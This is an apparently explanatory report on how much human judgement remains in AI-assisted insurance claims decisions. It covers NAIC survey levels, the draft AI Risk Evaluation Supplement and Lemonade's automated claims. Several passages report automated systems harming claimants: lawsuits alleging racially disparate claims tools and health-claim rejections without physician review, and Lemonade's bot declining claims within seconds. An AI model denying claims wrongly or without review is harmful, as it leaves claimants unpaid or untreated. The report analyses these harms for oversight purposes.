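# Automation, augmentation and support: how much human judgement remains in AI-assisted insurance claims decisions

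## How a claim is decided and where models enter

An insurance claim is a request for an insurer to pay for a loss under a policy. The insurer must decide whether the policy covers the loss and, if it does, how much to pay. In property insurance, an adjuster does most of this work, investigating the claim and deciding or proposing the payment. In health insurance, claims examiners, nurses and doctors share the work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, about 389,700 people in the United States worked in these four occupations in 2025. The bureau projects a 6% decline by 2035 and expects technology to automate some of their tasks.

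Insurers now use models at most stages of a claim. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators set common standards, sorts these uses into three levels: automation, where a model's output takes effect with no human intervention; augmentation, where the model suggests an answer to a person who decides; and support, where the model supplies information but suggests nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reports NAIC surveys in which 88% of car insurers, 84% of health insurers and 70% of home insurers used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. An insurer with a single marketing model would count towards these figures. The effect on a claimant depends on the stage of the claim at which a model is used.

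### A burst pipe

Suppose a pipe under a kitchen sink splits during a cold weekend while the owners are away. Water ruins a cabinet, part of the floor and some drywall, and the repairs will cost about $3,000.

**Report.** The owners stop the leak, photograph the damage and tell the insurer. Whoever takes the report has to ask when the owners left, whether the heating was on and what they have already thrown away. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, can conduct this exchange and sort the attached documents. Automated document sorting was already in use a few years ago. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) summarises answers from 194 home insurers, whose write-in comments mention a document classifier called DocBot.

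**Assignment.** Someone then has to judge how difficult the claim is and who should handle it. New adjusters start on small claims under supervision, so a $3,000 water claim may well go to a junior. The typical model here is a predictive score, which uses past claims to estimate how likely this one is to grow expensive, end in court or prove fraudulent. Of the 194 home insurers, 44 used models for this sorting, or triage. Another common use is subrogation, in which the insurer tries at the end of a claim to recover its money from whoever caused the loss, such as the maker of a faulty pipe fitting. Forty-four companies used models for this.

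**Coverage check.** Fixed rules, written in advance by a programmer, can determine whether the policy was in force on the day of the loss and what deductible applies. The rest of the check requires reading. The 2011 edition of Insurance Services Office's *Homeowners 3 Special Form*, a standard US home policy, covers water damage from an accidental discharge from the plumbing and the cost of opening a wall to reach the pipe, but not the pipe itself. When a pipe has frozen, the policy pays only if the owners used "reasonable care" to keep the building heated, or to shut off the water and drain the system. PropertyCasualty360's *Homeowners HO 00 03 03 22 Revisions* (2022) shows that the 2022 edition keeps that condition.

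A claim can depend on whether owners who left the thermostat low, and then lost power on the second night, used reasonable care. A language model can find the relevant clause, present it alongside the owners' account and draft an answer, but a person or a machine still has to judge how much care was reasonable.

**Investigation.** The adjuster establishes what happened and how far the damage goes. This can mean an interview, a visit, or an engineer's opinion on the cause. For the soft floorboards, the adjuster has to judge whether the rot came from this leak or from years of damp, because the policy excludes rot unless it was hidden, for instance beneath the floor, and came from a discharge of this kind. Image analysis is also used at this stage. A model trained on pictures of earlier losses estimates from the owners' photographs what is damaged and how badly. Gaffney counted 36 home insurers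 that used it. However, a photograph of a stained wall is weak evidence about the moisture behind it. Insurers also use fraud scores mainly at this stage, to send suspicious claims to a specialist investigator.

**Valuation.** The adjuster prices the repairs and then judges how much value the old materials had already lost. If the repairs cost $3,000 and depreciation is $600, the actual cash value (replacement cost less depreciation) is $2,400. The insurer first pays $1,400, which is the actual cash value less a $1,000 deductible, the part of any loss that the owners pay themselves. The owners get the other $600 once the repairs are complete, provided they insured the house for at least 80% of its replacement cost. The 2011 form waives that wait only for repairs that cost less than $2,500 and less than 5% of the insurance on the building, so it doesn't waive the wait for this $3,000 repair.

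Only 2 of the home insurers used models to determine a settlement amount, compared with 50 of the 193 car insurers in the NAIC's earlier survey. Part of the reason is probably that a car part such as a bumper has a catalogue price and its damage is visible from the outside.

The insurer either pays the claim or writes to explain why it will not. For small claims, a fixed rule can make this decision, such as one that releases any payment below a set amount if the fraud score is low. Home insurers mentioned automatic payment decisions in their comments, and a couple were researching models to approve and deny claims.

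**Dispute.** Owners who think the sum too low can send in their own contractors' estimates. In Florida they can also ask for free state mediation, according to the Florida Department of Financial Services' *What to Expect After Filing a Homeowners Claim* (2025). The standard policy also offers appraisal: each side appoints an appraiser, the two appraisers choose an umpire, and any two of the three can set the amount of the loss. The insurer judges whether the new evidence should change its decision. Models play a small part at this stage so far; one use insurers reported was software that gauges the intensity of complaints.

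These counts date from 2022–23 and exclude older statistical techniques, because the survey asked only about "more advanced" models. They also predate the newest kind of system, the agent, which is a language model that can operate other software and choose its own next step. An agent given the burst pipe claim could read the report, look up the policy, request an estimate from the photographs, compare the estimate with the policy and issue the payment. Insurers have been able to assign a person or a model to each stage separately, but an agent can complete several stages without stopping.

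### How a health claim differs

The largest difference is that a health insurer often decides before the patient gets any treatment, whereas the burst pipe is a loss that has already happened. A doctor who wants to order a knee scan may first need the insurer's agreement, which is called prior authorization. It is one form of utilization review, the insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary.

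Suppose an insurer's criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan, and a patient stopped after three because their knee kept locking. A fixed rule can detect that the patient didn't complete the six weeks, but a nurse or doctor has to judge whether the locking knee was a good reason to stop early.

*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) covers 93 health insurers, of which 76 sold individual plans. For those plans, 52 companies were using, planning or exploring models to approve prior authorization requests, 26 to work out whether a treatment needs authorization at all, and 9 to deny requests. Prior authorization ranked last of ten business areas for models in production, at 29%. The gap between 52 and 9 suggests that insurers are much more willing to let a model approve a request than deny one. A model that only approves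 requests still affects denials, because the requests it doesn't approve are the ones left for clinicians. Other tools check whether a medical record is complete, extract information from scanned documents, or compare the record with the clinical criteria.

After treatment the provider sends a bill, and adjudication begins. An examiner checks that the patient was eligible, that the billing codes match the care, and that the cost is reasonable for the diagnosis, then pays the claim, denies it or refers it to an investigator. There are many claims, and most of the information arrives already coded, so the work suits rules and scores. Humphreys found 27 companies with models, in use or in prospect, for checking outpatient medical codes on individual plans, 20 for determining eligibility, and 29 for automatically deciding claims that show no sign of fraud.

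A patient who is refused at either point can appeal. The insurer then has to review the medical judgement, ideally through a clinician who had no part in the first decision, and most plans allow a further appeal to a reviewer outside the company. The dispute may be about whether the patient gets the scan while it is still useful, whereas in the property claim it is usually about money.

### Output, recommendation, decision and execution

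An *output* is anything a model produces, such as a fraud score, a summary of a medical record, or an estimate that the kitchen needs $3,000 of work. A *recommendation* is an output that proposes what to do, for example "pay $1,400". A *decision* commits the insurer to an answer. *Execution* is carrying out the decision by sending the money or the denial letter.

Insurers separated these steps long before they had models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a common arrangement in which an adjuster investigates and writes a report, an examiner approves the claim, and the adjuster then negotiates and settles it. The examiner makes the decision, while the adjuster makes the recommendation beforehand and carries out the decision afterward. If a model does the adjuster's work, the examiner's formal role stays the same, though the job may differ in practice.

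Regulators do not always distinguish a model's output from the decision it informs. A draft of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, a set of questions for examining insurers, defines an AI system by its outputs, "such as predictions, recommendations, content", which influence decisions and are therefore separate from them. Yet the same draft defines an adverse consumer outcome as an "AI System decision (output)", which treats the two as the same thing. They are the same when the model's output determines the payment without human involvement, but when a person is involved, equating them hides whatever that person contributed.

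A claim involves many decisions, and insurers often automate some and leave others to people. For example, software might assign the burst pipe claim to a junior adjuster while a person still decides the payment. Someone may also have made the decision long before the claim arrived. If a manager has instructed the system to pay every water claim under $2,000 with a fraud score below 0.2, the manager used judgement in choosing those two limits, but no one judges the individual claims that meet them.

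### False approvals and false denials

An insurer can make two kinds of error when deciding a claim. In a false approval, it pays a claim the policy does not cover, or pays too much. In a false denial, it refuses or underpays a valid claim.

False approvals cost the insurer first and other policyholders later, through their premiums. An insurer may rationally tolerate quite a few of them on small claims. The burst pipe claim eventually pays its owners $2,000. If a careful review costs $100 of staff time (an invented but plausible figure), reviewing such claims saves money only if it stops more than one wrongful payment in every twenty claims.

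By the same arithmetic, an insurer has no reason to double-check its denials. A false denial saves it $2,000 unless the owners contest it, and leaves them with a wet kitchen. In health insurance, a false denial can leave the patient sicker. Claimants have a motive to report false denials, but they have to notice the error and have the energy to argue. Hardly anyone complains of being paid too much. So an insurer has to look for false approvals itself, through audits, and depends largely on claimants to tell it about false denials. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, adjusters who work for insurers aim to save the company as much money as possible, so they are not neutral either.

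For a given model, the two errors trade off. An insurer that lowers the fraud score at which it holds a claim will catch more fraud but also delay more honest claimants. It also matters who those claimants are. Cole and colleagues describe two lawsuits over alleged errors that harmed claimants. A class action alleges that State Farm's algorithmic tools for handling claims produced racial disparities that disadvantaged Black homeowners. A suit against Cigna followed a report that an algorithm had rejected health claims without a physician's review.

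### The insurer's basic duties

The NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997) is a model law for US states to enact that sets minimum standards for handling claims. Claims Journal (2011) reported that most states had adopted it. Three of its duties matter most here. An insurer must conduct a reasonable investigation before refusing to pay, accept or deny coverage within a reasonable time after the investigation ends, and promptly give a reasonable and accurate explanation when it denies a claim or offers a compromise.

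The NAIC's *Unfair Property/Casualty Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation* (1997) turns these into deadlines for claims like the burst pipe. The insurer has 15 days to acknowledge the claim and 21 days from receiving proper proof of loss to accept it, deny it or explain why it needs longer. It must pay an accepted claim within 30 days if nobody disputes the amount. A denial must be in writing and cite any policy provision it rests on, such as the clause on frozen pipes. If the owners object, the insurer must tell them that the state insurance department can review the matter. The claim file must be detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct what the insurer did. Deadlines vary by state; in Florida, for example, the insurer has 60 days from the report to pay the undisputed part or deny the claim in writing. The NAIC's *Unfair Life, Accident and Health Claims Settlement Practices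 Model Regulation* (1997) is the companion text for health claims.

Under the model Act, a breach counts as an unfair practice only if the insurer commits it flagrantly, or so often that it indicates "a general business practice". One adjuster's careless denial would rarely meet that test, but an AI model that makes the same mistake on every frozen-pipe claim in the state might meet it within a month. The Act dates from 1990, when there was little need to specify who investigates a claim, and it does not require a human to carry out the reasonable investigation.

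## The three levels as US insurance regulators define and count them

The labels automation, augmentation and support began as options on a survey form. The NAIC's rules on claims handling do not require a person to investigate a claim, so a state regulator has to ask an insurer to find out how much of the work people still do. The NAIC first asked car insurers in 2021, then home and health insurers, and is now adding the question to the documents examiners use.

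### The survey wording and the later definitions

The data instructions for the NAIC's *AI/ML Survey* had insurers list each model by name and enter one of four values for the level of decisions it influenced. Three of the values had short definitions, and the fourth was "Other". In August 2026 the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) published version 5.0 of a questionnaire for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The supplement defines the same three values slightly differently and has no "Other".

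| Level | Survey | Supplement, version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | "No human intervention on execution" | A system that "does not involve human intervention" |
| Augmentation | "Model advises human who makes decision - model suggests answer" | A system that "suggests an answer and/or advises a human who is making a decision" |
| Support | "Model provides information but does not suggest decision or action" | A system that "provides information but does not suggest a decision or action to a human" |
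| Other | No definition | Not an option |

The survey tied automation to execution, so software that calculates a $1,400 payment for the owners of the burst pipe and sends it without anyone acting counts as automation. Version 5.0 drops the words "on execution". Read literally, its definition covers only systems that no person touches at any point. Hardly any claims system fits, because a manager sets the payment limits, an adjuster handles the exceptions, and an owner who keeps complaining eventually reaches a person. Examiners will probably read the definition in the older sense.

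Neither text makes clear how to classify a delayed payment. Suppose the software queues the $1,400 for 24 hours, during which an adjuster can stop the payment but almost never looks at it. The money goes out without anyone intervening, which suggests automation. But the insurer could argue that the adjuster had the final say, and report the model as augmentation.

The definition of augmentation has also widened. In the survey the model had to suggest an answer, whereas in version 5.0 advice is enough. A model that prompts the adjuster to ask whether the heating was on gives advice but proposes no answer on coverage, so it counts as augmentation only under the newer definition. It does not fit the survey's definition of support either, because it suggests an action, so an insurer would have had to enter "Other".

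None of these definitions sets a minimum for how much the person must do. A claims examiner who approves forty recommendations an hour without opening a file still counts under them as a human making decisions with a model's advice. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the latest draft adds guidance on whether a reviewer has the authority, qualifications and review process needed to correct the model. That helps a regulator judge the reviewer, but the label would be the same however good the reviewer was.

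### From the survey to the examination room

The NAIC published its report on the car survey in December 2022. According to Mondaq (2022), a publisher of law firms' briefings, the subjects the NAIC might explore next included the level of decision-making, meaning the amount of human involvement. Regulators need information about individual companies as well as the market, so an NAIC committee told the working group to create a tool for identifying and assessing the risks that AI systems pose to consumers and to insurers' finances.

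The group circulated a second version on 5 November 2025. It then set aside a half-day session at that year's Fall National Meeting to edit the text live on screen, according to NAIC (2025) minutes. An early NAIC draft included the three levels in the definition of an AI system, as the degrees of autonomy such a system can have. They are no longer in that definition in Version 5.0, but appear in the glossary and in one field of one exhibit, "AI model type (automate, augment, support)".

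Twelve states piloted the tool from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Under the NAIC's plan (2026), they were to meet monthly, but they met nearly every week. Some states added the tool's questions to already scheduled examinations of an insurer's finances or its conduct towards customers, while others sent them as a one-off questionnaire. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that the pilot included property, life and health insurers.

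Until 2026 the NAIC called the document the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) still used that name in a letter of 21 July. The new name suits the document better because the document has no force of its own. Examiners use it alongside their existing handbooks, choose which of its four exhibits to send, and can rewrite the questions. The exhibits in version 5.0 work as follows.

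- **Exhibit A** asks for numbers. For each of thirteen areas of business, such as underwriting, claims and utilization review, the insurer states how many AI systems it uses and how many models have a direct impact on consumers or a material impact on its finances. It splits these by type of model.
- **Exhibit B** asks how the insurer governs its AI, either as a narrative or as a checklist. For systems with a direct consumer impact, the narrative version asks whether there is a human in the loop, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it brought the system in.
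- **Exhibit C** has fifteen questions about each high-risk model, including who built it, when the insurer last tested it, and whether it automates, augments or supports. The insurer sets its own criteria for high risk.
- **Exhibit D** covers data. It lists 25 kinds, from aerial imagery to voice analysis, and asks where the insurer gets each one.

Exhibit A treats any model that automates or augments decisions about consumers as having "direct consumer impact", and counts both kinds together. An insurer with ten models that deny claims unaided would enter the same number as an insurer with ten that advise an adjuster. Exhibit C would separate them, but only for models that the insurer itself has rated as high-risk. The consumer-impact columns exclude support models, which gives insurers a reason to classify borderline models as support.

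Insurers have mostly argued about scope. In its July letter, the ACLI objected that the definition of an AI system could cover fixed formulas and traditional scoring methods. It wanted the NAIC to exclude generalized linear models (GLMs), a standard statistical technique for relating factors such as a driver's age to outcomes such as the chance of an accident. It also wanted Exhibit D deleted, or at least limited to high-risk systems.

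The NAIC took comments on version 5.0 from 31 August to 29 September. It took comments on version 6.0 until 30 October and received more than 20 letters. The Legal 500 reports that version 6.0 let regulators excuse GLMs from Exhibits B to D. Version 7.0 lets them excuse GLMs and other predictive models, such as rule-based systems and fixed formulas, from the whole Supplement. It also confines Exhibit D to high-risk models, adds prior authorization to the examples of direct consumer impact, and asks insurers for documents to support their answers.

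The wider exclusion exists because rate filings already give regulators enough oversight of such models. That makes sense for pricing formulas, which insurers file with the state, but less sense for claims. The most completely automated step in the burst pipe claim is a rule-based system that pays every water claim under a set amount. A rate filing is about prices, so it would not normally describe that rule. Regulators don't have to grant the exclusion, and in a claims examination they would have good reason to refuse it.

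The working group planned to put version 7.0 forward for adoption at the Fall National Meeting in Texas on 14 to 17 November 2026. Whether the NAIC adopted it there is unconfirmed. The Legal 500's article is dated 18 November, the day after the meeting ended, but it still describes adoption as a plan and reports no vote. According to the article, the NAIC dropped the separate questions in Exhibit C on agentic AI and "proxy relationships", and simplified the one on testing. The article mentions no change to the field for automate, augment and support, so version 7.0 probably keeps all three labels.

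### Human involvement as one risk factor among several

The Supplement gives examiners questions to ask. The Model Bulletin of December 2023, which roughly half the states have adopted, sets out what insurers should do. It tells them to match their controls to the risk each system poses to consumers, based on five considerations: the nature of the decision, the type and degree of possible harm, how far humans take part in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the consumer, and how much the insurer relies on outside data and models.

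The Bulletin therefore gives human involvement no special status. An insurer may automate a decision if its controls are strong enough for the risk, and having a person approve each decision does not excuse the insurer from testing the model. The Bulletin doesn't assign weights to the five considerations or specify, for example, how much human involvement would make up for a model that nobody can explain, so the insurer initially makes that judgement.

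Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, gave the working group a similar list in August 2026. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) summarises his five factors as the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, whether the insurer can explain the system's outputs, how quickly the system's behaviour can change, and dependence on third parties. The main addition is speed of change, which matters because a supplier can update a language model overnight, and the insurer may then be running something quite different from the version it tested.

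Imsirovic then combined autonomy with importance, and his examples show why a level alone is a poor guide to risk. According to the NAIC minutes, he put the automatic processing of simple policy changes in a moderate category, where the insurer mainly needs clear limits and a way to reverse mistakes. An agent that routes and pays claims is also automation, but it needs the most demanding controls.

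Imsirovic also distinguished between two kinds of tool that only assist people. A research assistant for underwriters is fairly harmless, but a tool that prepares claim summaries for adjusters matters more. He thought the adjuster should have enough information, time and authority to question what it produces. Yet a summary normally counts as support, so Exhibit A excludes it from the models with direct consumer impact. Imsirovic's view seems better. If a summary of the burst pipe claim omits the owners' remark that they left the heating on, the adjuster may deny the claim in good faith even though no model recommended a denial.

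### System, model, use or decision

The NAIC's definitions apply the label to different things. In the survey, insurers labelled named models in a separate section for each use, so the same model could in principle have one label for triage and another for fraud detection. The glossary of version 5.0 applies the label to an AI system, while Exhibit C applies it to an AI model, which the glossary defines as a component of an AI system. If a company thinks an answer belongs to the system instead of the model, or the reverse, the instructions to Exhibit C tell it to discuss this with the regulator.

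Law firms noticed the difficulty during the pilot. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers to ask early how the regulator defined an AI system, and whether it wanted answers for each system or for the whole programme. In Coverager, the chief executive of an AI supplier describes his company's product, Voltaire, which drafts documents for claims staff. He says the drafting is automated but the underlying coverage position is not, and he expects an insurer to report the product as support, augmentation, automation "or some combination at different stages". He has an interest in making the product look safe, but his description is fair. However, Exhibit C has only one field per model for this answer.

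Using the model as the unit causes another problem, because a model's level can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a language model reads the burst pipe file and proposes a payment of $1,400, which an adjuster approves. The insurer then lets the software issue payments of up to $2,000 itself. The use has changed from augmentation to automation, but the name and version number in Exhibit C have not changed.

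Imsirovic argued that, for agents in general, an insurer has to control the prompt, the information the system retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions as well as the model, so approving a model may not amount to approving its deployment. He cited a review of more than 177,000 tools built for agents by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65% over 16 months, and the number of servers through which agents can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover software development generally, not insurance, where Imsirovic sees agents mostly in early pilots and low-stakes roles. They do suggest that giving an advisory system the ability to make payments is now mostly a matter of connecting an existing tool. Version 7.0 adds a question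 about which changes to a model lead an insurer to approve or test it again, and a change of permissions would be a sensible one to include.

Even a single use can involve two levels. In deciding water claims, an insurer might let a model approve claims outright but send every proposed denial to an adjuster. The model's approvals would then be automated, and the denials augmented. A single label for the whole use would be wrong for one group or the other, so the three levels apply cleanly only to individual decisions. No regulator could collect a label for each of millions of decisions on a form, but an insurer's own software could record them.

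### The burst pipe at several levels

The table classifies one plausible way of handling the burst pipe claim, up to the first payment of $1,400 and any dispute over it.

| Stage | What the model or rule does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Sorts the owners' photographs and receipts into the claim file | Automation of the filing, support for the adjuster |
| Assignment | Sends the claim to a junior adjuster because the predicted cost is low | Automation |
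| Coverage check | Shows the frozen-pipe clause beside the owners' account | Support |
| Coverage check | Adds a draft conclusion that the owners used reasonable care | Augmentation |
| Investigation | Displays a fraud score of 0.1 | Support |
| Valuation | Proposes $3,000 for repairs, which the adjuster can change | Augmentation |
| Payment | Releases $1,400 because the amount and the fraud score are both low | Automation |
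| Dispute | Rates the intensity of the owners' complaint | Support |

Small changes in the design would alter several of these answers. The same fraud score, calculated in the same way, could fall under any of the three levels. It is support if the screen shows only the number, augmentation if the screen also recommends an action, such as "refer to investigator", and automation if a high score freezes the payment without human involvement.

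In the payment row, a label on the payment step alone cannot show whether a person made the decision, because that depends on the earlier steps. If an adjuster has checked the coverage and the valuation, the software that sends the $1,400 only carries out a human decision, much as a payroll system does. If the $3,000 estimate went straight into the payment rule without an adjuster's review, the same software completes a decision that no person made.

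Assigning claims to adjusters is automation, because nobody reviews the routing, but it is less clear whether it has a direct consumer impact, since it neither grants nor refuses anything. Under Version 5.0, direct consumer impact has "less applicability" to internal functions that do not determine or materially affect an outcome for a specific consumer. But if the claim goes to a junior adjuster who mistakes the rot under the floor for old damage, where a senior colleague would have pulled up a board to check, the routing will have cost the owners money.

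The claim would also span several rows of Exhibit A. Assignment belongs under claims, and the complaint model under customer service. The fraud score could go under either fraud or claims, since the exhibit has a separate row for fraud but the glossary lists fraud detection as an example of a claims operation. If an AI agent handled everything from the first report to the payment, the insurer could enter it as one system labelled automation, and the form would not show the intermediate steps.

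### An older scale with two dimensions

Researchers who study how people work with machines faced this problem long before insurers did. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

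The scale for the choice of action has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then tells the person, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person.

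The NAIC's labels merge these two dimensions. Support describes a function, in which the model gathers or analyses information but does not make the choice, while automation describes a degree, in which no human intervenes, whatever the function. A document sorter that files the owners' receipts unaided therefore fits both labels, which is why the first row of the table above needed two answers. On the older scale there is no conflict, because the insurer has highly automated the gathering of information and has not automated the choice.

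The older scale also separates cases that the NAIC's labels group together. A system is at level 5 if an adjuster must approve a payment before it goes out, and at level 6 if the adjuster has 24 hours to stop it. A distracted adjuster therefore delays the payment at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. The difference matters a good deal for denial letters, because at level 6 a letter the adjuster overlooks goes out without anyone having considered the claim.

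The drawback is that an insurer with fifty models would have to rate four functions for each, making 200 separate judgements on scales of up to ten degrees. Two insurers could easily score the same product differently. The NAIC needed something a compliance department could fill in. A fair compromise might be to keep the three labels and ask insurers for them at each stage of the claim, with approvals and denials listed separately.

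### What insurers have reported

| Insurers | Survey | Companies | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% |
| Home | 2022–23 | 194 | 70% |
| Health | 2024–25 | 93 | 84% |

These percentages are shares of companies with some interest in AI, not of claims that AI decides or of models at each level.

Nine states ran the car survey under their powers to examine insurers' conduct. *NAIC Survey* reports that they included only companies that had sold more than $75 million of private car insurance in 2020, so the survey provides little evidence about small insurers. Claims was the most common use of models, reported by 70% of companies, while only 2% used them to prevent losses. These figures and those from the home survey are historical, because language models have improved so fast since 2021.

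Sources define the 88% figure differently. The full headline of *NAIC Survey* gives it as the share of insurers "using" AI. Mondaq, reporting the presentation of the results, gives it as the share that use AI or plan to, and Cole and colleagues also include companies that were only exploring it. The 84% figure for health insurers varies in the same way. The NAIC (2025) executive summary, which covers 93 companies across 16 states, reports that 84% already use AI, whereas Cole and colleagues give 84% as the share using, planning or exploring it. If 84% already used AI, the broader share must be at least that high and is probably higher. When two sources give different totals for the same insurers, the first thing to check is whether plans are included.

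Counts for individual uses, such as Gaffney's for home insurers, are more informative because models that set a settlement amount are closer to the final decision than models that sort claims. But even these counts do not distinguish between the three levels. Of the 50 car insurers that used models to determine settlements, one might pay the amount the model calculates, while another might show it to an adjuster as a starting point for negotiation.

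The same caution applies to the gap Humphreys found in prior authorization between the 52 companies with an interest in models that approve requests and the 9 with an interest in models that deny them. Some of the nine may only have been exploring the idea, and others may have had a model that proposed a denial for a doctor to decide, so the count does not show that models were denying care at nine insurers in 2025. AI may also have played a part in denials at the other 67 companies with individual plans, since a model that summarises medical records can influence a refusal without anyone calling it a denial model.

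European figures, which are also shares of companies, have the same limits. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, reported in 2024 that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI.

A count of models by level would still leave out the number of claims each model handles. Suppose an insurer reports 20 claims models, one classed as automation and the rest as support or augmentation. If the automated model pays 60,000 of the company's 100,000 claims a year, 60% of its claims decisions are automated, although only 5% of its models are. The count also depends on how a company divides its software. One insurer may report a single model for estimating damage from photographs, while a competitor reports separate models for roofs, floors and cars.

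Insurers supplied all of these answers themselves, and outsiders have little means of checking them. For its *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions* (2024), the NAIC told companies that it would keep their individual answers confidential and publish only totals. Under version 5.0, states will also keep replies to the Supplement confidential, so the pilot may not produce public figures.

Examiners can at least ask for evidence, and may need to. Imsirovic told the working group that when he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked him whether he was seeing this in written procedures. Imsirovic replied that it mostly came up in conversation and he had not seen much documentation.

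## Automated decisions with no person involved

In straight-through processing, an insurer handles a claim from report to payment with no person acting on it. This suits claims that are small, common and easy to document, such as those for a stolen phone or a vet's bill. A claim for a burst pipe is harder because the decision depends partly on how the owners behaved, but an insurer could still process it this way.

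### From report to payment

The software first applies eligibility rules to determine whether a claim may take the automatic route. Typical rules might require that the policy was in force, the type of loss is on an approved list, nobody was injured and the payment is below a limit. With a limit of $2,000, the pipe claim qualifies because the first payment is $1,400. A claim that fails any of these rules leaves the automatic route and goes to a person.

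The software then matches the reported facts to the policy. For a stolen phone, this may be a simple lookup. For a frozen pipe, no rule can directly test whether the owners used reasonable care, so the insurer has to substitute something the software can check, such as whether the owners ticked "yes" when asked if the heating was on, or whether a smart thermostat recorded at least 12°C throughout. If the owners answer "not sure", the claim leaves the automated process.

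A fraud model scores the claim next, and a score above the insurer's limit, say 0.2, also removes the claim from the automated process. Lemonade, a US insurer that sells mainly through an app, has worked roughly like this since its early days. Claims Journal's *Lemonade Boasts Claims Settlement Speed Record, AI Jim Answers Questions* (2017) mentions 18 fraud algorithms and a claims bot that forwarded anything needing repairs or further investigation to staff. *When life hands you lemons, a computer judges you*, a commentary by the law firm Bricker Graydon, gives the example of a customer whose flip-flops are stolen. The insurer pays the customer within seconds if the checks raise no suspicion, and otherwise passes the claim to a human handler.

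Valuing a claim can be trivial or difficult. The software can read the amount of a vet's bill from the invoice, but an image model has to estimate the cost of the kitchen repairs from photographs. The software then subtracts depreciation and the deductible to reach $1,400.

Many models also produce a confidence score, an estimate of how likely their answer is to be right. The insurer sets a minimum score, and a person reviews any answer that falls below it. Roots Automation (2026), which sells AI agents to insurers, lets its customers configure the confidence scoring and the business rules that send exceptions to a reviewer. If the pipe claim passes this last test, the software pays the $1,400 and keeps the file open for the remaining $600.

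### Who sets the thresholds

People made the judgements behind this payment months earlier, when they put water damage on the approved list, decided that a ticked box was enough evidence of heating, and set the $2,000 limit, the fraud limit of 0.2 and the minimum confidence. A manager who raises the fraud limit to 0.3 may change the outcome of thousands of claims without reading any of them.

There is a simple way to choose the confidence threshold. If a review costs $c$ and a wrong payment costs the insurer $L$, a review is worthwhile when the probability of error $p$ satisfies

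$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

With the $100 review cost used earlier and a payment of $1,400, that probability is about 7%, so the insurer would pay automatically at 93% confidence or more. For a $500 payment, it would accept 80%. This assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that a model's answers at 93% confidence are right 93% of the time. Someone has to check the model's accuracy against finished claims, and again when the mix of claims changes.

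The formula also includes only the insurer's costs. After a storm, when adjusters are overloaded, delays and overtime make each review more expensive, so the manager has a reason to lower the threshold even though the claims are no easier to decide.

### Lemonade and its 2021 dispute

Lemonade has published more about its automated claims than most insurers have. A customer reports a loss to a bot called AI Jim, usually records a video explaining what happened, and enters bank details. Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, states that the bot took 96% of first reports without human intervention and that the company automated roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. Only the second figure covers decisions, and presumably about two claims in five were passed from the bot to a person.

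The share of claims that Lemonade's bot handles to resolution has grown. Aragon Research's *Even Good AI Can’t Cover For Bad Management Decisions*, a commentary on the 2021 dispute, cites an earlier filing that put the share at a third. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* also reports large savings, with the cost of handling a pet claim falling from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025.

However, the 55% is a share of claims, and the automated share of the dollars is probably well below that. Lemonade adds that it pays many simple theft and standard pet claims almost instantly, that a person often reviews the incident before approval, and that some property damage and liability claims take longer. The bot passes claims to staff when it lacks the authority to settle them or when they raise concerns, and it assigns them according to staff members' specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule.

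The dispute began on 24 May 2021, when Lemonade posted a Twitter thread about using data science to lower its loss ratio, the amount it pays in claims relative to what it takes in. Finextra's *After awful AI tweets, Lemonade says it doesn’t use phrenology* reported that the company boasted its AI analysed claim videos for signs of fraud and could pick up "non-verbal cues" that traditional insurers missed. Vanian's *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I* (2021) reported that users took this to mean that software was reading customers' faces for dishonesty, and that some compared it to phrenology. Claims Journal's *Lemonade’s Tweet About AI-Driven Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021) reported that the news site Vice quoted experts who called emotion recognition unreliable and biased, and that Lemonade then deleted the tweet.

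In a blog post on 26 May, Lemonade (2021) said it used facial recognition only to spot the same person claiming under different identities, and that human investigators reviewed the flagged claims. The company also said it had never let AI reject a claim automatically and promised it never would.

Input's *Lemonade swears it totally isn’t using AI for phrenology* objected at the time that the retraction contradicted the company's own regulatory filings. In its report for 2025, Lemonade still tells investors that claims are "often paid or declined through our claims bot, AI Jim, within seconds", which is too fast for anyone to read a file. The company also lists incorrectly denying claims among the risks of its AI.

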